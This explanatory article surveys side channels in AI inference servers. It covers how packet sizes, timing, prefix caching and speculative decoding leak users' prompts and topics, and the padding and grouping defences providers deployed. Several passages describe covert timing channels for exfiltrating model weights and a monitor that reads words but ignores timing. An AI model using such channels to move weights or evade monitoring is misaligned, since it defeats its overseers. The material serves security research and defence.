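# Side channels in AI inference infrastructure and the security of weights, prompts and outputs

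## How a model server handles a request, and what a side channel is

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws, that depends on secret data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly run on shared servers, and answering requests (inference) produces many such signals. An outsider who measures them may learn something about what a user typed, what the model answered or how the model works inside. The secrets at risk range from one person's medical question to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who copies them run it.

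The idea comes from cryptography. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who carefully times a device's private-key operations may be able to work out the key, even if the underlying mathematics has no flaw. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, introduced the term "side channel" and extended the approach to other ciphers.

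### From arrival to last token

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how vLLM, an open-source serving engine, handled a request as of August 2025. A web front end accepts the request and splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text (a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. It then sends the request to one of several copies of the engine, where the request joins a queue. The engine works in steps. In each step, a scheduler selects some requests, the graphics processor (GPU) runs the model once over all of them, and the engine appends the resulting tokens to their requests. A request waits longer in the queue when other users have sent more work.

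Answering has two stages. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first output token. This is heavy on arithmetic, so a long prompt takes longer than a short one. In decode the model produces the remaining tokens step by step, and each step has to read all the weights from memory just to add one token to each answer. Engineers time the two stages separately. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token, and Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, attribute most of it to queueing and prefill. Inter-token time is the gap between successive output tokens, and it mostly reflects the pace of decode. For an answer of N tokens the user waits

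$$\text{time to first token} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{inter-token time}_i .$$

So anyone who can time a whole answer can estimate its token count, which is sometimes enough to reveal something about the answer. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research that inferred the target language of a translation from the number of output tokens.

Decode would be very slow if the model had to reprocess the entire text for every new token, so the engine keeps a KV cache of intermediate results, called "keys" and "values", for the tokens it has already processed. vLLM stores these in blocks of 16 tokens. Within a single request, the main risk is that someone with access to the server's memory could read the cache. Reusing the cache between requests also creates a risk of leaking information through timing.

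That reuse is called prefix caching. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the engine can reuse the stored results for the shared opening and run prefill only on the rest. This is a cache hit. The match has to start at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. To find matches, vLLM computes a fingerprint (a hash) for each full block from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint, then compares block by block until the first difference. A 17-token prompt fills one block and puts one token in a second, so only its first 16 tokens can be reused. A hit shortens the time to first token but doesn't speed up decode.

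If two customers share a cache, the second customer's first token arrives sooner when the first customer has recently sent a prompt with the same opening, so the delay that one customer observes depends on the other's text. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), providers describe keeping cache entries for between about five minutes and 24 hours. The standard precaution is a cache salt, a value that the engine mixes into the first block's fingerprint so that only requests with the same value share entries. Requests with different salts lose the speedup that sharing would have given them.

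Requests also affect one another when they share no text. Under continuous batching, many users' requests run in shared steps, joining and leaving between steps. This is economical because one pass over the weights serves dozens of answers. In each step, vLLM first gives each running answer its next token, then admits waiting prompts, by default in order of arrival, until the step reaches a fixed budget of tokens (2,048 by default on the GPU that Sun and Xiao mostly used). A request's wait therefore depends on how much work the other requests need, and a cache hit can save time for other requests too. When Sun and Xiao placed 16 requests behind one with a 1,024-token hit on an otherwise idle engine, all 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. A hit can also lower the bill, change which other entries stay in the cache, or make steps faster after the GPU has stood idle.

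Speculative decoding makes the speed of an answer depend on its content. A method that takes little compute proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together in one pass. In an example from the vLLM project's 2026 post *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*, the draft proposes "sunny and warm outside". The main model accepts "sunny" and "and" but replaces "warm" with "clear", and the engine discards "outside", so one pass produces three tokens instead of one. With k proposed tokens, a pass yields between one and k + 1 tokens, and the acceptance rule leaves the statistics of the main model's output unchanged. The number accepted depends on how predictable the text is. Boilerplate comes out in quick bursts and unusual phrasing more slowly, so the timing of an answer carries some information about its wording.

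Finally the tokens travel to the user. Most chat services stream, which means that they send each token, or each small group of tokens, as soon as it exists. Encryption hides the letters but not their number. McDonald and Bar Or give the relation for the ciphers that web encryption (TLS) commonly uses:

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where C is a small constant. If every packet carries one token, a packet with a ten-letter token is seven bytes longer than a packet with a three-letter one, and anybody on the route can see that. TLS was never meant to hide length, so this is no flaw in TLS. Streaming simply makes length far more informative than it would be if the whole answer arrived in one piece.

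Every step of handling a request runs on hardware that moves data through processor caches and memory, draws power and emits faint radio waves, all of which vary with the calculation in progress. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys such leaks across ordinary processors, GPUs and custom chips. It points out that a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, while a neural network may hold billions of numbers and its leakage can differ from layer to layer. An attacker who wants a large model's weights therefore has to recover much more than a key's worth of data, and recovering one layer exposes only part of the model.

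### Side channels, covert channels, breaches and bugs

Official definitions of a side channel still reflect the term's origin in cryptography. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, refers to leakage from a "cryptosystem" and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. Researchers who study language models also use the term for systems in which the secret is a sentence or a set of weights.

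A covert channel, unlike a side channel, needs a deliberate sender. NIST's *covert channel* entry describes two cooperating parties who pass information in a way that violates the security policy, although neither exceeds its own access rights. Both kinds of channel may use the same physical signal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives timing as the example. An outsider may infer secrets from delays that happen to depend on the computation, or an adversary inside the data centre may add delays on purpose to send out a coded message. The paper calls both side channels, which is common but a little unfortunate, because they need different defences. Making the signal too noisy for the observer may be enough to prevent an accidental leak. A deliberate sender can repeat the message until it gets through the noise, so the defender has to work out how many bits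 per second the channel can carry and how long it would take to send something as large as a set of weights.

In a breach, the intruder gets past an access control and takes the data itself, for instance by copying the file that holds the weights. Moving the stolen data out of the secured system is called exfiltration. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates chatbots' timing and packet-length leaks from cases in which the content itself is exposed, such as shared conversation links that turned up in search engines.

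Most of the leaks in this field come from software working as intended, not from bugs. Prefix caching, for example, is meant to process repeated text faster, and that difference in speed is the leak. A patch can usually fix a bug with little downside, but closing one of these leaks tends to make the service slower or more expensive, which explains much of the argument over defences.

### What is at stake, and who can observe it

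*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of commercial model services and sorted the things worth protecting into six classes. The two that matter most for side channels are the model itself (its weights and design facts such as the number and size of its layers) and user data (prompts, uploaded files, conversation history and outputs). System prompts, which are developers' standing instructions to a model, form a separate class, but they leak in the same ways as any other prompt.

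Another asset is the monitoring pipeline, which a provider uses to check what its models and users are doing. It can include classifiers that screen text and inference verification, which re-runs a model to check that a response is what the model should have produced. A monitor that reads conversations holds sensitive text, and if it uses its own model, it also produces the signals described above. A covert channel is dangerous when a monitor reads the words of an answer but ignores their timing.

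How much an observer can learn depends on what the observer has access to. An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's wireless network can watch encrypted traffic. Another tenant, meaning a customer or account that shares a server with others, can time its own requests. Some tenants are customers of a model service, who only send and receive text. Others rent part of a machine, run programs on it and can sometimes measure the processor cache. Whoever controls the machine, such as a cloud operator or an intruder with administrator rights, can see nearly everything, unless the workload runs in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that encrypts the workload and isolates it from the machine's operator. Someone near the machine can measure its power use and radio emissions.

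| Signal | On the network | Another tenant | In control of the machine | Physically near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of a user's encrypted packets | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Delays in the observer's own requests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Processor-cache and memory activity | No | Only with code on the same machine | Yes | In some cases |
| Power draw | No | On some shared hardware | Yes | Yes |
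| Radio emissions | No | No | With physical access | Yes |

One person can hold several of these positions at once. An internet provider can open an ordinary account with a model service, for example.

### How researchers score a leak

In most experiments, the observer tries to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user asked about a particular topic or whether the cache holds a particular text. The true positive rate is the share of real cases in which the observer correctly answers yes. The false positive rate is the share of other cases in which the observer wrongly answers yes. Advantage, the measure that Sun and Xiao use, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An observer who guesses scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1.

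Advantage is a good measure of whether a channel exists, but a practical observer cares most about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Two observers with the same advantage can have very different precision. An observer with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has an advantage of 0.8, and so does one with rates of 0.8 and 0. If only one case in a thousand is real, fewer than one in a hundred of the first observer's alarms are correct, while all of the second observer's are. Precision depends on how common the real cases are as well as on the quality of the measurement.

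In an analysis that Sun and Xiao made after their runs, the observer answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials in which another tenant had sent the text, and in 1 of 782 trials in which nobody had. With so few false alarms to count, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below 0.61 per cent. At that limit, a "cached" answer is right at least 62 per cent of the time when one candidate text in a hundred is in the cache, but the minimum falls to 14 per cent when one in a thousand is. This problem is worse for a network observer who looks for a rare topic in bulk traffic.

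Many measurements produce a score instead of a yes or no, so the observer has to choose a threshold. A strict threshold gives few false alarms but misses many real cases. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds as the area under a curve. One common curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and random guessing scores 0.5 on it whatever the mix of cases. McDonald and Bar Or use another, which plots precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate). On this curve, random guessing scores the share of real cases in the test data. They sent each model 10,000 queries on their target topic and up to 11,716 on other subjects, so guessing would score a little under a half on that mix, and far less on traffic in which the topic is rare. An area of 98 per cent shows that the two groups of traffic look different, but what an eavesdropper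 could do with that difference depends on the precision under a realistic mix.

Reliably picking a prompt from a closed list is also a much weaker ability than reading whatever somebody wrote. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, a user put questions to a program that looks up passages from Wikipedia, and the observer had to identify which of four candidate passages the program had retrieved first. The observer was right in 97 per cent of cases on an idle server and in 85 per cent at half of the server's capacity, against 25 per cent by chance. But the observer was given the four candidates and knew when the user was asking. Without such a list, a single block of 16 tokens can take 10 to the power of 80 different values if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Language is predictable, so an observer would not need to try them all, but reconstructing the text would still require many correct answers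 in a row while it stays in the cache. Sun and Xiao say that confirming a text's presence does not amount to extracting it.

Sun and Xiao prove the converse for services that read content only through cache lookups. If no observer can tell whether a given text is in the cache, then no observer has an advantage in choosing among candidates of equal length either. A defender can therefore sensibly start with the yes-or-no question of whether a text is cached, even though a yes on its own may give an attacker very little.

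### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Captures of encrypted traffic from real services show whether a signal reaches the network, but researchers usually supply the prompts. McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 commercial models with a hundred phrasings of one question about money laundering and, for comparison, questions from Quora. They warn that real traffic may behave differently.

Laboratory experiments can reveal more about causes because the experimenter knows what the cache holds and can change one thing at a time. But the experimenter also chooses the load, hardware and settings, which may not match those of a real service. Sun and Xiao's advantage was at least 0.98 at loads up to half of the server's capacity, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 at three quarters, largely because the server had already discarded the target text. An audit of a commercial service tests real operating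 conditions and can reveal that a company shares a cache between customers. However, its result applies only to the day of the test, and a null result may only mean that the signal was too faint for the method to detect.

A proof covers every observer within its assumptions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, but those assumptions can be restrictive. Sun and Xiao's theorems assume that the duration of a step does not depend on the content of the text. This rules out mixture-of-experts models, a widely used design that sends different tokens through different parts of the network. Trials of defences are limited too, because a defence that stops the published attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. These trials also tend to stay in the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 per cent of defence studies included a commercial service, compared with 64 per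 cent of attack and measurement studies. They found only four attack or measurement studies of side-channel observers and one defence against them, and they treat these counts as lower bounds. There was no public benchmark for such leaks, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

Hardware measurements provide the most direct evidence about weights, but under conditions least like those in a frontier data centre. Much of the work that Mohammadi and colleagues survey concerns image-recognition networks, often on small or reprogrammable chips, and they list threats to transformers, the design behind language models, as a direction for future research. A successful measurement on one of these smaller systems proves that the arithmetic leaks information, but it doesn't show how long the same approach would take on a model with a thousand times as many weights spread over many processors.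 Estimates of that come mainly from expert assessments, which can also consider attacks that nobody has demonstrated in public and compare them with plain theft. Outsiders can do little to check these assessments, which deserve the most trust where the experts explain the reasoning behind their estimates.

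## What encrypted chat traffic reveals

Encrypting a chat leaves the size and timing of each packet visible because the network still has to deliver the packet, and hiding them would mean sending extra data or making the user wait. Some ciphers obscure the size slightly by encrypting data in fixed blocks of, for example, 16 bytes. But McDonald and Bar Or noticed that nearly all the chatbots they looked at used stream ciphers, which don't obscure the size. Bar Or gives an older example from early Google search, where typing a Z brought back fewer results than typing an E, so the size of the encrypted reply gave a clue to the letter.

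A streamed reply of 300 tokens can give an observer 300 packet sizes and 300 arrival times. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) gives the example of a model answering a question about Portugal, which sent "Port" in a packet of 95 bytes and "ug" in one of 93. Subtracting the 91 bytes of fixed wrapping leaves 4 and 2, the number of letters in each token. Carlini and Nasr, whose abstract Schneier reprints in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), learned the topic of some conversations from the gaps between packets. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that under speculative decoding, packet sizes also reveal how many tokens each step produced. The prompt usually travels in a single message, so an observer sees only its total length and has to infer the rest from the reply.

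### From token lengths to text

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that token lengths can be enough to guess the words. The researchers examined 15 services, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the assistants built into Notion and ClickUp, and found that most of them leaked token lengths. The affected vendors did not pad or compress replies before encrypting them.

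Many different sentences can fit the same list of word lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English offers nearly 800,000 ways to fill the two gaps, and a paragraph has many more possibilities. To narrow the choice, they trained a language model to propose the most likely text for a given list of lengths. This works because each sentence limits what the next is likely to be about, and because assistants have a recognisable style and reuse stock phrases. The team reported reconstructing 27 per cent of replies accurately and identifying the correct topic for 53 per cent. In their illustration, an assistant asks a user what a rash looks like, and the reconstruction has it asking what the rash feels like. "Look" and "feel" have the same number of letters, so they can't be distinguished by length, but an eavesdropper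 would still learn that the conversation was about a rash.

These percentages depend heavily on the material. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the eavesdropper cannot check a guess, so a mostly wrong sentence looks as convincing as a nearly perfect one. In a December 2025 interview, McDonald suggested that secrets such as passwords may be at risk even when reconstruction fails, because the token lengths could cut the number of candidates enough for an attacker to try them all. He inferred this from the method without running an experiment, but the argument seems sound for passphrases made of ordinary words.

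Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding filler of random length to every streamed message, both from models it hosts and from other providers' models reached through its gateway. OpenAI's programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach its models, sent exactly two tokens per packet in 2023. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number varied by October 2025, which defeats the original method of reading off token lengths.

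### What remains when the lengths are hidden

Turning streaming off removes the token-by-token sizes, and McDonald and Bar Or recommend it wherever users don't need to watch the text appear. An observer can still estimate the number of output tokens from the total response time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, tested what someone who already knows the application's purpose can learn from this estimate.

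The researchers first tested translation. Models built mainly for English can need up to 13 times as many tokens for the same content in a language that was rare in their training data, and even multilingual models need more tokens for some languages than for others. The number of bytes per token and the length of the output relative to the input therefore point to the target language. By measuring response times for up to 50 requests from the same user to models on rented servers, the researchers identified the language with an average precision of 76 to 83 per cent across three translation models, each with 10 to 13 candidate languages. A user's language preference often reveals their nationality or ethnicity.

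The second case was classification, where an application asks the model to label a text and explain the label. Explanations tend to be longer for some labels than for others. When the examples in the prompt reinforced this difference in length, the researchers inferred GPT-4o's label from exact token counts with a success rate of 86.9 per cent. With response times measured over the internet, their success rate was 74.7 per cent.

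Cryptographers usually judge whether a system hides enough by testing for indistinguishability. A tester picks one of two conversations at random and shows an observer only the resulting traffic, and the observer guesses which conversation it was. The system passes if no realistic observer can do noticeably better than chance for any allowed pair of conversations. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied an indistinguishability framework to encrypted model traffic and showed that real services with streaming APIs are insecure under it. They also predicted private attributes in medical and financial applications, with 71 to 92 per cent accuracy on a vLLM server and 50 to 90 per cent on ChatGPT.

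This kind of test is very demanding. If every token travels in its own packet, even two replies of the same total length fail if their text divides into tokens differently. To pass, a service has to give its traffic the same shape whatever the conversation is about, which means sending filler, holding tokens back, or both. Soleimani and colleagues found that defences trade security against responsiveness and bandwidth. Providers have chosen defences with less overhead that only make the observer's job harder, so whether they are good enough depends on what an observer is trying to do.

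### Recognising one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or, who both worked at Microsoft, tried only to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. This is easier than reconstruction and doesn't require exact token lengths. They added random spaces to the money-laundering and Quora questions sent to the 28 models so that caching would not reveal the repeats. Then they trained classifiers on packet sizes, timing, or both, and tested them on the 20 phrasings, out of a hundred, that the classifiers had not seen.

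For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier reached an area under the precision-recall curve of more than 97 per cent, compared with a little under 50 for guessing. The paper's text puts these 17 above 98 per cent, but only 13 reach that in its table. Google's Gemini models scored 82 to 84 per cent and Amazon's Nova models 71 to 78. Size was usually a stronger signal than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100 per cent and timing alone no more than 64. Timing did better than size for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6 per cent on OpenAI's servers and 93.4 on Microsoft's, so the leak depends on how a company serves a model as well as on the model.

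The classifiers had learned more than the typical length of an answer. In live trials, Bar Or saw them identify the topic while the reply was still arriving, and questions about money or laundry machines did not trigger them. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its wording more varied, made no statistically significant difference. More training data helped, at least for GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, where the researchers expanded the dataset to 121,111 conversations.

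One limitation is that McDonald and Bar Or tested a single question in a hundred wordings, not a broader subject. Answers to "Is money laundering illegal?" resemble one another far more than conversations about political dissent do, for example. The researchers also didn't test conversations with several turns, which they expect to leak more. An eavesdropper would probably need a separate classifier for each model, and gathering the data for one took the researchers about a week.

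### When the topic is rare

Most people never ask a chatbot about money laundering. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, 100 are on the topic and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 conversations. So

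$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 11,000.

At the same ratio of 10,000 to one, McDonald and Bar Or project a precision of 100 per cent for 17 of the 28 models if the eavesdropper sets a strict threshold and accepts catching only 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations. For eight models, the projected precision stays at 100 per cent even when the eavesdropper catches half. The table gives some of their results.

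| Model and host | Tokens per message | Precision when catching 5% | Catching 20% | Catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
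| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

This is consistent with the calculation above, because the strict threshold removes nearly all the false alarms. But the researchers scaled up the false-alarm rate from their test set rather than observing 10,000 conversations for every target, and a test set with no false alarms gives 100 per cent precision at any ratio. The sudden drops in the table show how little data was used to estimate these figures. Four models have a precision of 10.5 per cent, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 comparison conversations would produce, and 2,340 is a fifth of the Quora questions. If the test sets were about that size, seeing no false alarms is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.13 per cent. At that rate, only about 1.5 per cent of the alarms from a detector that catches a fifth of the targets would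 be correct.

The true precision could be anywhere between those figures, and measuring it would require tests on far more unrelated traffic. In its November 2025 post about the attack, Microsoft says the estimates are projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data, but still calls the threat practical.

Such a detector can do harm despite its low precision. At 0.9 per cent precision, a flagged conversation is about 90 times likelier than average to be on the topic, which may be enough for a government that is choosing whom to watch more closely and will accept being wrong about most of them. Precision also rises if people return to a subject. If one user in 10,000 raises the topic in two separate conversations, and the detector's mistakes are independent, then about 45 per cent of the users it flags both times are real targets. In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent,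 since somebody whose question about banking law is wrongly flagged today may well ask about it again tomorrow.

### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds filler of varying length to each message. Token grouping holds several tokens back and sends them together. Packet injection mixes dummy packets with real ones. They measured padding on live traffic from Microsoft's servers and simulated the other two on recorded traffic. Their summary uses results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to all three defences.

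| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Other models benefited more. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models in the simulation. Dummy packets cut the size-based score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent but did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash. Grouping alone is unreliable, since Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time and still scored about 99 per cent. Padding doesn't change the timing, and the filler tends to average out over a long reply, so the total size remains informative.

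Microsoft considers its padded service no longer at practical risk, even though the attack still scored 92.9 per cent against padding. The earlier results help explain why. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4 per cent against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers, but its projected precision was only 2.3 per cent for an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the targets. Projected precision was still 100 per cent for an eavesdropper who wanted only a twentieth, so Microsoft's judgement rests on a small amount of data and on today's classifiers. McDonald recommends both padding the traffic and sending tokens in groups of about ten, and thinks users would hardly notice because models now write so quickly.

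McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined, and several never answered. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral pad their streamed replies with random text, much as Cloudflare does. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably for engineering reasons. OpenAI's padding is on by default and adds a small overhead, but developers can switch it off if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI, according to the documentation for one of its programming libraries (OpenAI, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*).

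Padding leaves a bigger gap when another company builds a product on a padded model. It protects only the connection between the model provider and that company's server. The server removes the padding and streams the text to the user over a second connection, often one token at a time, because common web frameworks have no built-in padding. *NetEcho*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, compared seven kinds of deployment and found full protection in only one, the chat pages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. It also tested how accurately an eavesdropper could sort medical and legal conversations into ten topics each, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. On GPT-4o's API, which grouped tokens, accuracy was 73 per cent for medical topics and 81 per cent for legal ones. On a chatbot that the researchers built on a GPT model with an ordinary web framework, it rose to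 92 and 89 per cent. Using a padded model behind the chatbot made little difference, with accuracy at 92 and 90 per cent.

They then reconstructed entire conversations, prompts included, and report recovering about 70 per cent of the information on average. That is a much stronger claim than Weiss and colleagues made, but the conditions were favourable. The prompts came from structured medical and legal datasets, the observer could query the same application beforehand, and a reconstruction counted as successful at 50 per cent similarity in meaning. Someone watching a specialised medical chatbot may have roughly these advantages, but an internet provider looking at general ChatGPT traffic does not.

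### Traffic from agents

Much of the newer work concerns agents, programs that use a model to plan a task and carry it out by repeatedly calling tools and other models. An agent sends far more requests than a person typing questions, and the order and size of those requests reflect its task. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, which identifies the agent a user is running and uses that to infer likely facts about the user. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866.

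Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models, and several thousand runs by teams of two to five agents. Their classifier, using only a team's encrypted traffic, correctly identified which of ten kinds of task the team was doing, such as bug fixing, contract analysis or clinical reasoning, about 86 per cent of the time. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 67 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

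When the researchers removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes, accuracy fell to between 54 and 59 per cent, more than five times the level of guessing. Even with padding, then, the timing of a team of agents' calls would reveal part of what the team is doing. The most useful single measurement was the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model, whereas the padding that providers have deployed covers the model's replies.

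The setting was artificial, however. The models ran on the researchers' own server, the captures contained no ordinary internet noise, every agent used the same small model, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list. Accuracy dropped from 83 to 52 per cent when the agents communicated in a different pattern from the one in the training data. Real companies organise their agents in many ways, so an eavesdropper would often encounter patterns the classifier had not been trained on.

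Some organisations want to use this leak themselves. *ANT* (2026) presents a dataset of agent traffic to help companies audit their networks for unapproved agents without reading what employees write. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) raises doubts about this approach. The company would need a capture point on the network and a trained classifier for every agent and provider, and would get only a probable answer that doesn't identify the program or the person responsible. If the classifier also infers topics, the company comes close to reading what employees write, which it meant to avoid.

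## Token timing and speculative decoding

Padding hides how large each packet is but not when it leaves the server, and under speculative decoding that moment depends on how predictable the text is. If the draft, often a smaller model, gave a proposed token probability p and the main model gives it probability q, the main model accepts the token with probability

$$\min(1,\; q/p).$$

A token therefore always passes if the main model rates it at least as probable as the draft did.

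Two invented replies illustrate the effect. In both, each word is one token, the draft proposes three tokens per step (so a step yields at most four), and every step takes 30 milliseconds. Slashes separate the steps.

| Reply | Tokens in each step | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please do not hesitate / to contact us / if you have / any questions | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 120 ms |
| Your / rash / began / after the / oysters / so avoid / shellfish and / ring / Leila | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 270 ms |

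Both replies have 12 tokens, so without speculation both would take 12 steps. With speculation, they take different numbers of steps, so an observer who can't read either reply can still tell the stock phrase from the personal advice. The difference shows up in the timing whether the server sends each token in its own packet or sends all of a step's tokens together. In the second case, it also shows up in the packet sizes.

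When every proposal has the same independent chance α of acceptance, a step with k proposals yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With three proposals, that is 2.95 tokens per step at α = 0.8 and 1.62 at α = 0.4. Real acceptance rates are less regular. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Speculative Decoding*, found that they varied within a single answer, between answers and between kinds of task. A simple method that copies phrases from earlier text did especially well at code editing, for instance, because edited code repeats much of the original. So the pace of an answer can hint at what sort of work the model is doing.

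### How common it is, and what a busy server changes

Speculative decoding was in wide use by 2026. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's AI Overviews in Search and its Gemma 4 models among the applications, and vLLM, SGLang, Hugging Face and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM among the serving systems with built-in support. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes PayPal's test of the technique for a shopping assistant. A service may not have speculative decoding switched on even if its engine supports it, and outsiders often have to infer whether it does from measurements.

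Speculation helps less with large batches. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved school maths problems with EAGLE, a method that adds small prediction layers to the main model instead of using a separate draft model. Speculation made the server 1.73 times as fast with one request at a time but only 1.21 times as fast with 128. A lightly loaded GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, but on a full one, checking tokens that turn out to be wrong displaces useful work. Under heavy load, speculation can be slower than ordinary decoding. Long contexts are an exception, because reading the KV cache then becomes the bottleneck. *MagicDec* (2024) reported up to twofold speedups for batches of 32 to 256 requests with moderate to long texts.

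The leak doesn't necessarily shrink with the speedup. In the invented example, a large batch might stretch each step from 30 to 60 milliseconds, but the replies would still need four and nine steps. The timing would be noisier, because the length of a step depends on everybody's requests, but the number of tokens per step would stay the same. The leak would disappear only if the operator turned speculation off at busy times.

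### The first demonstration

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, were the first to show that such differences in speed reveal something about encrypted conversations. They informed OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. Classical timing attacks often depend on differences of microseconds, which are hard to measure remotely. A language model may take a sizeable fraction of a second to produce a single token, so the differences can still be measured over the internet. The leak comes only from techniques that save work on easy text, such as speculative decoding. Storing the weights at lower precision speeds up all text equally, so it doesn't cause this leak.

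The researchers tested five of these techniques on open systems that they ran themselves. An observer of the encrypted traffic could tell two known prompts apart almost every time. In a more realistic test, the observer had to decide whether a conversation was about medical advice or coding. After several exchanges, the observer was right in 89.5 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the technique, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The observer learned considerably less from a single reply. The models differed between techniques, so the range doesn't show which technique leaks most.

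Carlini and Nasr also studied an active attacker, who can add text to the user's prompt but sees only the timing of the reply. Their example is a company whose product wraps its own template around text that stays on the user's device. Such an attacker can make the product send many variations of the same request and combine the results. With 100 variations, the researchers always identified which of 1,000 known questions the user had asked.

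To recover private details, they exploited the gap in ability between the draft and the main model. Some questions about the hidden text get a quick or a slow response depending on the true answer. From the delay, they could tell whether a guess at a number's first digit was right, with 97.2 per cent accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter main model and 99.3 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's abstract mentions phone and credit card numbers, but the secret in these tests was a whole number between 1 and 1,000. Recovering a card number would require a correct result for every digit, and the errors would accumulate.

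The results on ChatGPT and Claude are much more limited. Carlini and Nasr first tested whether OpenAI's models answered easy requests faster than hard ones. The GPT-4 release of June 2023 did not, but the GPT-4 Turbo release of April 2024 answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. This suggests that OpenAI had adopted some technique of this kind, but does not show which one. The researchers could then distinguish a request to GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers from one for 50 random numbers with 94.7 per cent accuracy.

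Accuracy against Claude 3 Opus was at first much lower, at 60 per cent in a similar test, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which blurred the timing. The researchers used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held, and correcting for this raised accuracy to 100 per cent.

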